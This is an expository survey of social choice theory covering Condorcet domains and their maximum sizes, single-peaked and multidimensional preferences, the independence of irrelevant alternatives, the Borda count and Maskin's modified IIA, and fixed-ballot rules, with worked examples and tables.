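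This proof holds for any number of voters. Extremal restriction is the exact condition for transitivity when the number of voters is even, as Jain showed, but it is stronger than necessary when the number is odd. Indifference also makes exact conditions harder to find. Jain gives one condition for transitivity with an odd number of voters, and separate conditions for quasi-transitivity with three voters, four voters, and five or more.

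So far every voter has had the same set of possible rankings. Barberà and Ehlers (2007), in *Free Triples, Large Indifference Classes and the Majority Rule*, let the restriction differ from voter to voter. In one of their examples, the voters are also the candidates and stand in a line. Each voter is indifferent among the candidates to their left and among those to their right, but may rank these two groups and themselves in any strict order. Of any three candidates, only the middle one can rank all three without ties. Barberà and Ehlers prove that majority decision is then quasi-transitive for any number of voters.

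### How large a Condorcet domain can be

A larger Condorcet domain gives voters more orders to choose from, so mathematicians have long asked how many orders one can contain. In 1978 Johnson conjectured that the maximum for m alternatives was 2^(m−1), the number of single-peaked orders on one axis. Abello and Johnson disproved this in 1984, but Craven, unaware of their work, made the same conjecture in 1992. In *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026), Karpov, Markström and colleagues give the exact maximum for up to eight alternatives and the largest known domains for up to 25.

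| Alternatives | All strict orders | Single-peaked on one axis | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 524,288 | at least 3,155,366 |

Fishburn devised a rule that produces the nine orders for four alternatives, numbered 1 to 4. The rule applies to every set of three alternatives. If the middle number in the set is 2, alternative 2 must not rank first of those three. If the middle number is 3, alternative 3 must not rank last of those three. The orders that remain are 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124, 3142, 3412, 3421, 4312 and 4321.

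We can also combine two Condorcet domains into a larger one. In every order of the first domain, we replace one fixed alternative with each order from the second in turn. Three alternatives from the same domain, or two from the first and one from the second, still satisfy one of the original never conditions. If one comes from the first and two from the second, the one from the first is never in the middle, because the inserted alternatives stay together. Combining domains with k and m alternatives gives a domain with k + m − 1 alternatives, and its number of orders is the product of the numbers of orders in the original domains.

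Karpov and colleagues used a supercomputer to find the domain with 20 alternatives and 3,155,366 orders. Each time we insert it, we add 19 alternatives and multiply the number of orders by 3,155,366, which is a factor of 3,155,366^(1/19), or about 2.198139, per alternative. The largest Condorcet domains on m alternatives therefore grow at least as fast as 2.198139^m, slightly faster than the previous lower bound of 2.1973^m. Raz proved that they grow no faster than c^m for some constant c. The number of all strict orders, m!, grows faster than any such power, so the share of them in even the largest Condorcet domains approaches zero as m increases.

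However, the number of orders in a domain is a poor measure of how freely voters can express their views. In the record domains for 20 alternatives, only five or six alternatives ever come first. Faliszewski and colleagues prefer to measure the average distance from a randomly chosen order to the nearest order in the domain, counted in swaps of neighbouring alternatives. By this measure, the largest domain for eight alternatives, which has 224 orders, covers the possible orders less well than some group-separable domains with only 128.

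### What singles out the single-peaked domain

Puppe asks which Condorcet domains meet three requirements that one might want any society's preferences to meet.

- *Minimal richness.* Every alternative comes first in at least one order.
- *Maximal width.* The domain contains two completely opposite orders.
- *Connectedness.* We can get from any order to any other by swapping two neighbouring alternatives at a time, without leaving the domain.

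He proves that every Condorcet domain that meets all three conditions is single-peaked. The set of all single-peaked orders on an axis also meets them, so it is the largest such domain for a given pair of opposite orders.

The table of never conditions leads to a short proof. Use one of the two opposite orders as the axis, and let a, b and c be any three alternatives from left to right. The domain contains orders that rank them a b c and c b a. By connectedness, a series of swaps leads from the first to the second. For these three alternatives there are only two direct routes:

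- a b c, a c b, c a b, c b a
- a b c, b a c, b c a, c b a

Any series of swaps must pass through all four orders of at least one route. Since a Condorcet domain allows at most four orders of any three alternatives, the domain contains exactly the orders on one route. Minimal richness rules out the first route, because b never comes first on it. So the domain contains the orders on the second route, where b never comes last. This holds for every a, b and c, so all the orders are single-peaked on the chosen axis.

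If we drop any one of the requirements, other domains also qualify. Fishburn's nine orders are connected and include the opposites 1234 and 4321, but alternative 2 never comes first. The club's eight orders meet the other two requirements but are not connected, because no single swap can take a member from preferring the seaside to preferring the mountains. If we don't require opposite orders, one domain that qualifies is the one in which w always comes first or second and y is never last among x, y and z. It contains w x y z and w z y x, which we saw earlier fit no common axis.

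Puppe presents his theorem as a conditional defence of single-peakedness, and he regards connectedness as the most restrictive requirement. The club example shows why one might reject connectedness. The club's members fall into two camps with no intermediate opinions, which is plausible for a group, and majority decision still works well for them.

### Policies with two or more dimensions

Suppose now that a three-member committee must set spending on both schools and roads. Each member has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it. The proposals, written as (schools, roads) in millions, are a = (1, 1), b = (5, 1) and c = (3, 5).

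| Ideal budget | Squared distance to a | Squared distance to b | Squared distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 9 | 17 | a b c |
| (5, 2) | 17 | 1 | 13 | b c a |
| (2, 4) | 10 | 18 | 2 | c a b |

The rankings form a Condorcet triple, even though each member has a single ideal point and ranks proposals by their distance from it. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such cycles can extend over the whole space. If every policy loses to some other policy, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

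A natural generalization of single-peakedness to several axes does not guarantee transitivity. It requires that if one alternative lies between two others on every axis, no voter ranks it below both. Elkind and colleagues prove that we can always choose two axes on which every profile of up to four alternatives meets this condition, and three axes that work for up to 16. With enough axes, the condition therefore allows every profile, including those that produce Condorcet cycles.

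Changing the voting rule does not help either. *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments* (Ehlers and Storcken 2002) proves that with distance-based preferences in two or more dimensions, every social welfare function that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA is dictatorial. Earlier proofs, such as Border's in 1984, required an unlimited range of policies. Ehlers and Storcken's theorem also covers bounded sets, such as all the budgets a government can afford, provided the set has no thin tails and its interior is in one piece.

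Geometry explains why a second dimension makes such a difference. For any two proposals, the line halfway between them separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. For three proposals that form a triangle, the three halfway lines meet at a point and divide the plane into six regions, one for each strict order. If all the angles of the triangle are less than 90 degrees, this point is inside the triangle. Voters with ideal points near it can have any of the six orders, so Arrow's theorem applies and implies that one voter is a dictator over these three proposals. Ehlers and Storcken then show that the same voter must be the dictator for every other pair. On a single line, the voters' ideal points can never produce all six orders, so Arrow's theorem does not rule out majority decision.

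The conditions on the shape of the policy set matter. Suppose the available policies form two small squares, A and B, that are far apart. A voter whose ideal point is in one square prefers every policy in that square to every policy in the other. A rule can then let one voter decide which square ranks higher and how to rank the policies within A, while a second voter ranks the policies within B. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and IIA and has no dictator. But if a line of further policies connects the squares, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA must again let one voter dictate the whole ranking.

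## Why majority decision is independent of irrelevant alternatives

Restricting the voters' preferences can make the majority relation transitive, but majority decision satisfies IIA with or without a restriction. On a restricted domain, IIA applies only to pairs of profiles in the domain.

Suppose that every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles. Then the number p of voters who prefer x to y is the same in both, and so is the number q who prefer y to x. Since x R y if and only if p ≥ q, and y R x if and only if q ≥ p, the social ranking of x and y is also the same. Majority decision therefore satisfies IIA on every domain, whether the number of voters is odd or even and whether or not R is transitive. Single-peakedness contributes only transitivity, which makes majority decision a social welfare function.

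Livson and Prokopenko state IIA in a form that shows this separation clearly. They write a profile as a table with a row for each pair of alternatives and a column for each voter. A rule that satisfies IIA then consists of separate functions, one for each row. Every column is an ordering, but because each function uses only one row, the results for all the rows may not form an ordering. Restricting the domain limits what the columns can contain, and on a suitable domain the results always form an ordering.

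The exact wording of IIA matters when voters can be indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against a similar condition that sometimes goes by the same name. Under that condition, if the same voters find x at least as good as y in two profiles, x must be socially at least as good as y in both or in neither. Majority decision violates this condition. Suppose one voter prefers y in both profiles, while another is indifferent in the first and prefers x in the second. In both profiles only the second voter finds x at least as good as y, but y wins one vote to none in the first and ties with x in the second. IIA itself does not apply here, because the second voter's ranking of x and y has changed.

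IIA also allows a rule to treat different pairs differently. The encyclopedia's example is a transfer of money from Peter to Paul. Each man prefers to have more, whether Peter is rich and Paul poor or the other way round. A rule can satisfy IIA and still approve the transfer only when Peter is rich, because the two cases involve different pairs of social states. Majority decision produces a tie in both cases because it is neutral, meaning that it treats all pairs alike. An objection to this result therefore applies to neutrality rather than to IIA.

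### Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship

Weak Pareto also holds on every domain, since an alternative that everyone strictly prefers to another wins all the votes.

Non-dictatorship requires a domain varied enough that no voter always prevails. For single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, it is enough that for each voter the domain contains a profile in which that voter's peak is not the median. In that profile, the voter prefers their own peak to the median, but the median wins. With two voters, a profile in which they have opposite orders is enough, because every pair ties and neither voter prevails.

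Some natural domains fail this test. Suppose an odd number of voters have fixed incomes and, in every profile, their preferences are single-crossing when the voters are ordered by income. The social ranking is then always that of the voter with the middle income, so this voter is a dictator by Arrow's definition despite having only one vote.

### The Borda count on a single-peaked domain

The Borda count always yields an ordering. With three alternatives, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, and the totals determine the social ranking. The Borda count violates IIA even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three voters have the order a b c and two have b c a, and the two then change to b a c. All three orders are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c.

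| | Two voters have b c a | Two voters have b a c |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a against b | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| Borda points for a | 6 | 8 |
| Borda points for b | 7 | 7 |
| Borda points for c | 2 | 0 |
| Borda ranking | b a c | a b c |
| Majority ranking | a b c | a b c |

No voter has changed their ranking of a and b, but the Borda count reverses the social ranking of the two because an alternative's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives in all its pairwise contests. In the first profile, a receives three votes against b and three against c, while b receives two against a and five against c. When the two voters move a above c, a gains two votes in its contest with c and overtakes b.

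However, whether the Borda count satisfies IIA depends on the domain. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, considers voters who may have only the orders x y z, y z x and z x y. Voters who prefer x to y all rank x immediately above y, and those who prefer y to x all place z between them, so the votes on x and y determine the difference in their points. If a share s of the voters prefer y to x, x leads y by (1 − s) − 2s = 1 − 3s points per voter, so x ranks above y when s is less than one third.

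Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule on this domain that satisfies IIA, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness and always gives an ordering. If a third of the voters have each order, symmetry requires a three-way tie. By IIA, x and y then tie whenever s is one third, and positive responsiveness determines the result for every other value of s. Majority decision uses a threshold of one half and produces a cycle. So on this domain both rules satisfy IIA, but only the Borda count always gives an ordering. On a single-peaked domain with an odd number of voters, both rules always give an ordering, but only majority decision satisfies IIA.

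### Repairing cycles

Copeland's method also produces an ordering from every profile, by ranking alternatives according to how many others each defeats by a majority. If the majority relation is already a strict order, Copeland's method reproduces it. If three alternatives form a Condorcet cycle, each has one win and they all tie.

This repair violates IIA. Holliday and Kelley use two three-voter profiles in which the first and third voters prefer a to b and the second prefers b to a. In the first profile, the orders are a b c, b a c and a b c. Copeland's method gives a two wins, b one and c none, so a ranks above b. In the second profile, the orders are a b c, b c a and c a b, which produce a cycle, so a and b tie.

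Any other repair also violates IIA. Suppose that a rule always gives an ordering, and agrees with majority decision whenever the majority relation is itself an ordering. Take a profile with a majority cycle and any two alternatives x and y. Move all the other alternatives below both of them, in the same strict order for every voter, without changing how anyone ranks x against y. The majority relation is now an ordering, so the rule ranks x against y as the majority does. If the rule satisfied IIA, it would rank them the same way in the original profile. The same argument applies to every pair, so the rule would reproduce the cycle, which contradicts the assumption that it always gives an ordering.

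With an even number of voters, Copeland's method can violate IIA even within a single-peaked domain. If two voters have the orders b a c and c b a, b beats a and the other pairs tie. Copeland's method turns this into an ordering with b above both a and c. But if the first voter changes to b c a, both b and c beat a, so b and c tie, although neither voter has changed their ranking of b against c. The fixed ballot described earlier breaks such ties without violating IIA.

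### Removing an alternative

IIA compares two profiles for the same set of alternatives. People often take it to mean that removing an alternative should leave the others in the same order, but that is a different condition, because removing an alternative changes the set.

Arrow added to the confusion by motivating IIA with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is natural to suppose that everyone's preferences stay the same, so there is no second profile to compare. If we cross the dead candidate off the social ranking, the others keep the same order under any social welfare function, including the Borda count.

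A stronger requirement is that the remaining candidates keep their order when we delete one candidate from every ballot and apply the rule again. The Borda count fails this requirement, as every strict scoring rule does on Fishburn's seven-voter profile. Borda can fail it even when preferences are single-peaked. In the Borda example above, b leads a when two voters rank the candidates b c a, but if we delete c from every ballot, a leads b by 3 points to 2.

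Majority decision ranks a and b the same way after a third alternative c is deleted, because the deletion does not change the votes on a against b. On a single-peaked domain, the shortened rankings remain single-peaked, so with an odd number of voters the new majority relation is also an ordering. In the earlier example of four budgets, the social order was 2 3 1 4. If we delete budget 3 and vote again, the result is 2 1 4.

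IIA does not guarantee that deleting an alternative leaves the social ranking of the others unchanged. A committee might use majority decision for three alternatives but let its chair decide when only two are left. On a single-peaked domain with an odd number of voters, majority decision and the chair's rule both satisfy IIA, but deleting an alternative can reverse the order of the other two. Conversely, if deleting alternatives never changes the ranking of those that remain, even when only two are left, then IIA holds, because the social ranking of x and y must match the result when only x and y are on the ballot, and that result can depend only on how the voters rank those two.

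Maskin keeps the set of alternatives fixed and represents an absent alternative as one that every voter ranks last. If the domain is unrestricted, removing an alternative is then a change of profile, so IIA applies. If preferences are single-peaked on a fixed axis, this works only for an alternative at one of the ends, because no voter ranks any other alternative last. To remove an alternative that lies between two others, we have to delete it from every voter's ranking.

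### Where Arrow's proof stops

By Arrow's theorem, if the domain is unrestricted, any rule that satisfies IIA and weak Pareto and always produces a social ordering has a dictator. Call a group decisive for a over b if a is socially strictly preferred to b whenever every member strictly prefers a to b, whatever the other voters prefer. The usual proof shows that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair, and then narrows such a group to a single voter, who is the dictator.

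Suppose that a group is decisive for a over b and that the axis is a, b, c. To show that the group is also decisive for a over c, let its members have the order a b c and let everyone else rank b first. Society ranks a above b because the group is decisive for that pair, and b above c by weak Pareto, so it ranks a above c by transitivity. Since the voters outside the group may rank a and c either way, the group is decisive for a over c by IIA.

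To show that the group is decisive for c over b, the proof needs a profile in which the group's members have the order c a b and everyone else ranks both c and b above a. Weak Pareto would then put c above a, and the group's power would put a above b, so c would be above b. But the domain does not contain the order c a b, because it ranks the middle alternative last. The profile is therefore unavailable, and the argument stops. The table shows four such steps.

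| Group is decisive for | To be proved decisive for | Order of the members | Orders of the others | Are all the orders single-peaked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | a over c | a b c | b a c or b c a | yes |
| a over c | b over c | b a c | b c a or c b a | yes |
| a over b | c over b | c a b | c b a or b c a | no |
| a over c | a over b | a c b | c a b or c b a | no |

Ehlers and Storcken prove the steps that still hold when the alternatives form a whole line. If a group is decisive for a over some b to its right, it is also decisive for a over everything to the right of b, and for everything between a and b over b. The same is true with left and right swapped. However, a group that can move the outcome left cannot necessarily move it right.

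The reduction to a single voter also fails on every Condorcet domain, including those that are not single-peaked. On an unrestricted domain, we carry it out by dividing a decisive group into two parts. Members of one part have the order x y z, members of the other have z x y, and everyone outside the group has y z x. The whole group prefers x to y, so x is socially above y. If x is also socially above z, the voters with x y z have prevailed against everyone else on that pair. Otherwise z is at least level with x and therefore above y, so the voters with z x y have prevailed against everyone else on z and y. In either case, we can extend the smaller group's power to all pairs and divide it again. But the three orders form a Condorcet triple, which no Condorcet domain contains, so we cannot assign them to voters on such a domain.

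### Maskin's objection to IIA

Maskin accepts one argument for IIA, that it prevents spoilers. His example, inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, uses invented figures.

| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Trump, Kasich, Rubio | 40% |
| Kasich, Trump, Rubio | 35% |
| Rubio, Kasich, Trump | 25% |

Trump has the most first places, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would overtake Trump with 60 per cent of the first places. No voter would have changed their preference between Trump and Kasich, so ranking candidates by first places violates IIA. These preferences are single-peaked with Kasich in the middle, and majority decision ranks Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third both before and after the change.

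But Maskin considers IIA stronger than necessary to prevent spoilers, and objects that it discards evidence about how strongly people feel. He uses the same preferences as the Borda example above, with 55 per cent of the voters ranking a b c and 45 per cent changing from b c a to b a c. Nobody ranks c first, so c does not take first places from a or b. But its position may still be informative, because a voter who places c between b and a probably has a stronger preference for b over a than one who ranks them next to each other. On this view, the Borda count is right to respond to the change.

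To justify this inference, Maskin imagines an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the alternatives, so any three utilities are equally likely to belong to them in any order. If a voter's utilities are 10, 6 and 0, adjacent alternatives differ by 4 or 6, while the first and last differ by 10. The difference between first and last is always the largest, so the expected difference between a and b is greater when c lies between them. If the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, it is exactly twice as great, which matches the points in the Borda count.

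Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA. It requires the same social ranking of x and y in two profiles only if each voter ranks x against y the same way in both and places the same number of alternatives between them. The Borda count satisfies modified IIA, because these two facts determine the difference between the points a voter gives to x and to y. Majority decision satisfies it too, because it satisfies the original IIA. Ranking candidates by first-place votes still violates modified IIA, because in the Trump example no voter changes the number of candidates between Trump and Kasich.

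Maskin's main theorem assumes a continuum of voters with strict preferences and an unrestricted domain. It shows that the Borda count is the only social welfare function that satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and ranking consistency. Continuity requires a strict social preference to remain after any sufficiently small change in the shares of voters who have each preference order. Ranking consistency requires that if separate groups of voters all produce the same strict social ranking, its top alternative also comes first when the groups vote together. Majority decision satisfies all the theorem's conditions except unrestricted domain.

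With three candidates, this result requires ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules that satisfy modified IIA, weak Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness on an unrestricted domain. One of his rules, which Maskin cites, amounts to a Borda count with unequal weights. It divides the six strict orders into the two Condorcet triples and multiplies each voter's points by 6 plus the share of voters whose orders belong to the same triple. The rule satisfies modified IIA because a voter's preference between x and y, together with whether the third candidate lies between them, determines which triple the voter's order belongs to.

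These alternatives disappear with four or more candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that for any finite number of voters with an unrestricted domain, only three rules satisfy modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, its reverse, and the rule that always declares a complete tie. Of these, only the Borda count satisfies weak Pareto, and the result does not require continuity or ranking consistency. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, also extend Maskin's characterization to finitely many voters, by requiring that the social ranking not be too sensitive to small changes in preferences.

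### The case for keeping IIA

Arrow's later argument for IIA is not very strong. He pointed out that we cannot observe people's preferences among alternatives that are not available. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a reply by the political scientist Gerry Mackie about the 2000 American presidential election. IIA prevents the ranking of Bush and Gore from depending on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right, but it also excludes their preferences about Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as observable as any other candidate's.

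Manipulation is a better reason to keep the condition. Suppose that three voters have the order a b c and the other two truly have b a c. The Borda count selects a, by 8 points to 7. If the two report b c a instead, it selects b, which they prefer. Their false report is also single-peaked, so checking for single-peakedness would not detect it. Under majority decision, it would change only the vote between a and c, which a would still win by 3 to 2. The political scientist Iain McLean, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that without IIA "you have gross manipulability". Consistent with this, the Borda count satisfies IIA on the Condorcet triple domain. Maskin reports that Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi found this to be essentially the only domain of three alternatives on which voters cannot manipulate the Borda count.

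The evidence of intensity also depends on which alternatives are on the ballot. Suppose five voters have the order a b c and two have b c a. The Borda count ranks a above b by 10 points to 9. Now add d at the right end of the axis, so the orders become a b c d and b c d a. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, b leads a by 16 to 15. By Maskin's definition d is not a spoiler, because nobody ranks it first, but adding it puts b above a even though the same five of the seven voters still prefer a to b.

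Maskin's inference has a further weakness when preferences are single-peaked on a fixed axis, because the alternatives are no longer interchangeable. A voter whose peak is a must have the order a b c, and so cannot place c between a and b however strongly they prefer a, while a voter whose peak is b can place c between b and a. In the original five-voter example, the Borda count therefore gives each b c a voter twice as much weight on the pair a, b as each a b c voter. Maskin's theorem still holds, because it assumes an unrestricted domain.

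Holliday and Kelley also doubt that intensity should count in voting at all. Maskin replies that even if intensity has no place in elections, it is central to much of welfare economics, which Arrow's framework also covers. That reply seems fair when comparing distributions of income, but a committee voting on a budget has less reason to abandon IIA.

Holliday and Kelley want to weaken IIA for a different reason. They measure one candidate's advantage over another using only the votes on that pair, but let the advantage needed for a strict social preference depend on the rest of the profile. A two-to-one majority may be enough in an ordinary profile but not in a cycle, where each candidate loses to another by the same margin. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), Holliday and Pacuit propose a related condition, Coherent IIA, and prove that it and five other axioms together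 single out one method for deciding when a candidate defeats another. Holliday and Kelley favor a context-dependent standard because of cycles, so their argument gives little reason to weaken IIA on a domain where majorities cannot cycle.

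## Other rules that meet the same conditions, and what singles out majority

On a single-peaked domain, many rules besides majority decision satisfy weak Pareto and IIA and always give an ordering. For example, a committee that wants to make spending increases difficult can adopt the rule that a larger budget ranks above a smaller one only if every member prefers it. The result is an ordering as long as members' preferences are single-peaked and no member is indifferent between any two budgets.

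### Adding fixed ballots

We can build this rule, and many others, by extending the earlier remedy for an even number of voters, which added one fixed ballot. We now add n − 1 fixed ballots, all single-peaked on the voters' axis, to the ballots of n voters and apply majority decision to all 2n − 1. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) explains why such a rule meets Arrow's conditions. The total is odd, so the result is an ordering, and the fixed ballots never change, so IIA holds. The voters outnumber the fixed ballots by one, so an alternative that they all prefer to another ranks above it. The rule is also anonymous, which rules out a dictator if the voters' preferences can vary enough.

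Suppose that nobody is indifferent and that m of the fixed ballots rank x above y. Then x needs n of the 2n − 1 ballots to beat y, so n − m of the voters must rank x above y. The table shows four rules for three voters on the axis a, b, c. The last column gives the social order when one voter ranks the alternatives a b c and the other two rank them c b a.

| Fixed ballots | Votes b needs against a | Votes c needs against b | Votes c needs against a | Social order |
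|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c, c b a | 2 | 2 | 2 | c b a |
| a b c, a b c | 3 | 3 | 3 | a b c |
| a b c, b a c | 2 | 3 | 3 | b a c |
| b a c, b c a | 1 | 3 | 2 | b c a |

In the first row, the two opposite ballots cancel, which leaves ordinary majority decision. In the second, both fixed ballots have their peak at the left end, so the right-hand alternative of any pair wins only if all three voters prefer it. In the last row, b loses to a or c only if every voter prefers that alternative to b, while a majority decides between a and c.

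If we allow repeats, there are ten ways to choose two fixed ballots from the four single-peaked orders of a, b and c, and each gives a different rule. With five voters and four fixed ballots, there are 35.

Fixed ballots can also produce a two-thirds rule. A committee of nine can add five ballots with their peak at the left end and three at the right end. A larger budget then needs six of the nine votes to beat a smaller one, while a smaller budget needs four to beat a larger one. The winner is the median of all 17 peaks, which is the fourth smallest of the members' own peaks.

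### Every rule on a continuous axis

Ehlers and Storcken study alternatives that form a continuous line, where voters may have any single-peaked preference. They describe all the rules that satisfy weak Pareto and IIA in this setting, including those that treat voters differently. One ordering for each group of voters, together with a tie-breaking rule, determines the social welfare function. With n voters there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty group and the whole electorate.

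The ordering for a group S gives the social preference on every pair when all members of S prefer the left-hand alternative and everyone else prefers the right-hand one. On an endless line, voters with these preferences on every pair have no peak, but IIA still lets us fill in the ordering, because for any particular pair some single-peaked profile contains the same disagreement. By weak Pareto, the ordering for the empty group always ranks the right-hand alternative higher, and the ordering for the whole electorate always ranks the left-hand one higher.

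Suppose Ann and Ben share a thermostat. This leaves two orderings to choose, one for when Ann wants the lower temperature and Ben the higher, and one for the reverse.

| Ann wants lower, Ben higher | Ben wants lower, Ann higher | Resulting rule when neither is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| lower is always better | higher is always better | Ann is a dictator |
| nearer to 20 degrees is better | nearer to 20 degrees is better | if they disagree, the temperature nearer to 20 wins |
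| nearer to 20 degrees is better | nearer to 10 degrees is better | Ben decides between any two temperatures from 10 to 20 |

Under the last rule, Ben's power is limited to that range. If both temperatures are below 10, the higher one wins unless Ann and Ben both prefer the lower. If both are above 20, the lower one wins unless they both prefer the higher.

The proof of the theorem starts from the way a group's power spreads along the axis. Let a, b and c be three alternatives from left to right, and suppose that the ordering for S ranks b no higher than a and no higher than c. When everyone else opposes them, the members of S then get at least a tie for a against b, so their power spreads to a over c. The other voters get at least a tie for c against b, so their power spreads to c over a. Since S and the other voters cannot both win between a and c, no group's ordering can rank the middle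 of three alternatives last or tied for last. Each ordering therefore improves up to some turning point on the axis and gets worse beyond it. It may jump at the turning point, in which case it need not have a best alternative.

The voters in any profile can be arranged from left to right by their peaks. Between two neighbouring peaks, voters with peaks to the left prefer the left-hand alternative of any pair, and all other voters prefer the right-hand one. By IIA, the social ordering on this stretch matches the ordering for the group on the left. Ehlers and Storcken join these stretches and show that the whole social ordering also has a single turning point. This point is the median of 2n + 1 points, which are the n voters' peaks and the n + 1 turning points of the orderings for the groups of the 0, 1, 2, …, n voters with the leftmost peaks.

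The remaining pairs of alternatives do not lie on the same stretch. The spread of power settles most of them, but sometimes neither side wins, for instance because the relevant ordering ranks the two alternatives equally or because some voters are indifferent. Then everything between the two alternatives ranks above both, and everything outside them ranks below both, so the tie-breaking rule can rank the two either way without making the social relation intransitive.

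Conversely, any collection of orderings with this shape gives a rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, provided adding members to a group never reduces its power and the two extreme orderings are as described. If the rule is anonymous, a group's ordering depends only on its size, so there are only n + 1 orderings. The two extreme ones cancel, and the other n − 1 act as fixed ballots. Anonymous rules can therefore differ from the fixed-ballot rules only in how they break ties.

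Ehlers and Storcken also use their theorem to find the largest domain that includes all single-peaked preferences and keeps majority decision transitive when the number of voters is odd and at least three. This domain consists of all orderings that never rank the middle of any three alternatives last, or tied for last, among the three. This condition is Arrow's version of single-peakedness.

We can check that no other ordering can be added. Suppose that one voter ranks b no higher than a or c, and a at least as high as c, while two other voters have the single-peaked orders c b a and b a c. Both of these voters prefer b to a, so b is socially above a. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the first voter's ranking decides those. Socially, a is then at least as high as c, and c at least as high as b, so the relation is not transitive. If the first voter prefers c to a, the mirror image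 of this profile gives the same result. For larger electorates, we can add pairs of voters with opposite orders.

Ehlers and Storcken (2008), in *Arrow's Possibility Theorem for one-dimensional single-peaked preferences*, say that majority voting is transitive if and only if every voter's preference is single-peaked. That is true only of domains that include all single-peaked preferences. Single-crossing and group-separable domains need not meet this condition.

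### Anonymous rules on other domains

Hervé Moulin had already used fixed ballots in 1980, for rules that choose one alternative on an axis. As Elkind and colleagues report, he proved that an anonymous and Pareto-optimal rule gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences only if it chooses the median of their n peaks and n − 1 fixed ballots. If we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that the rule depend only on the voters' peaks, there are n + 1 fixed ballots. If these are all for the same alternative, it wins even when all the voters share a different peak.

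Moulin later proved a similar theorem for social welfare functions. It assumes finitely many alternatives, strict orders for both the voters and society, and a domain that contains every single-peaked order on the axis. It also requires monotonicity, which means that extra support for x never turns a win for x into a loss. Under these assumptions, every anonymous rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA is a fixed-ballot rule. The ten rules for three voters and three alternatives are therefore the only ones that meet these conditions.

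*Anonymous monotonic social welfare functions* (Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra, 2006) extends this to every Condorcet domain that contains an order and its reverse. Anonymity, IIA and monotonicity give each alternative x a quota against each alternative y, the smallest number of votes with which x beats y. The task is to find n − 1 fixed ballots that reproduce all the quotas at once.

For each number r below n/2, Sethuraman and colleagues consider the pairs in which x needs at most r votes to beat y. On a Condorcet domain, these pairs form a consistent partial ranking. We can complete it by ranking the remaining pairs either as in the given order or as in its reverse, which gives two ballots that agree on exactly the pairs in the partial ranking. If n is odd, the ballots for all values of r make up the required n − 1. If n is even, the one remaining ballot ranks each pair as the rule does when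 the voters split equally.

The pair of opposite orders is essential, as a counterexample with three voters shows. Each voter must have one of the orders a b c d e f, d b c a f e, e a c b f d and f b a c e d. One vote is enough for a to beat e or f, for b to beat d or f, and for c to beat d or e. A majority decides every other pair. The result is always an ordering, but adding two fixed ballots and taking the majority cannot reproduce it. The two ballots would have to disagree about a and d, about b and e, and about c and f, so one of them would put the later letter first in at least two of these pairs. Suppose it ranks d above a and e above b. It must also rank a above e and b above d, because one vote is enough for a and b to win those pairs, and this makes a cycle. The other cases are similar.

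### What neutrality adds

A fixed ballot favours some alternatives over others unless another fixed ballot cancels it, and neutrality rules out such favouritism. Under any fixed-ballot rule, the quota for x against y and the quota for y against x add up to n + 1. Under a neutral rule the two quotas must be equal, so each is (n + 1)/2. This is possible only if n is odd, and the rule is then majority decision.

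*May's theorem in one dimension* shows that if voters have strict single-peaked preferences, a rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and transitivity if and only if n is odd and the rule is majority decision. This result does not need a monotonicity condition, whereas May's original theorem required positive responsiveness.

That condition is no longer needed because power spreads along the axis. Suppose that n is odd and (n − 1)/2 voters could get at least a tie when all the others opposed them. Their power would spread to a strict win on another pair, whatever the others preferred, and by anonymity and neutrality every group of that size would have the same power on every pair. Two such groups with opposite preferences would then both win, which is impossible. So the smaller group loses, and the (n + 1)/2 voters on the other side win. Their power spreads too, so any group of at least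 (n + 1)/2 voters wins on every pair.

If n is even, no rule meets the conditions. In the earlier two-voter example, and whenever half the voters have b a c and half c b a, Pareto requires b to rank above a, but anonymity and neutrality require c to tie with both. Exact ties therefore lead to intransitivity under every neutral and anonymous rule that satisfies Pareto, not only under majority decision.

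### The robustness of majority decision

Neutrality singles out majority decision on single-peaked domains, but other rules might work on domains where majority decision fails. Dasgupta and Maskin compare rules by the domains on which each one works. They assume a continuum of voters with strict orders. A rule "works well" on a domain if it satisfies Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and generic transitivity, which allows failures only at finitely many vote shares. Their neutrality condition requires the rule to treat all pairs of alternatives alike, and so includes IIA.

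- If any rule works well on a domain, so does majority decision.
- If a rule differs from majority decision on a domain where majority decision works well, and does so for more than isolated profiles, then there is a domain on which majority decision works well and the other rule does not.

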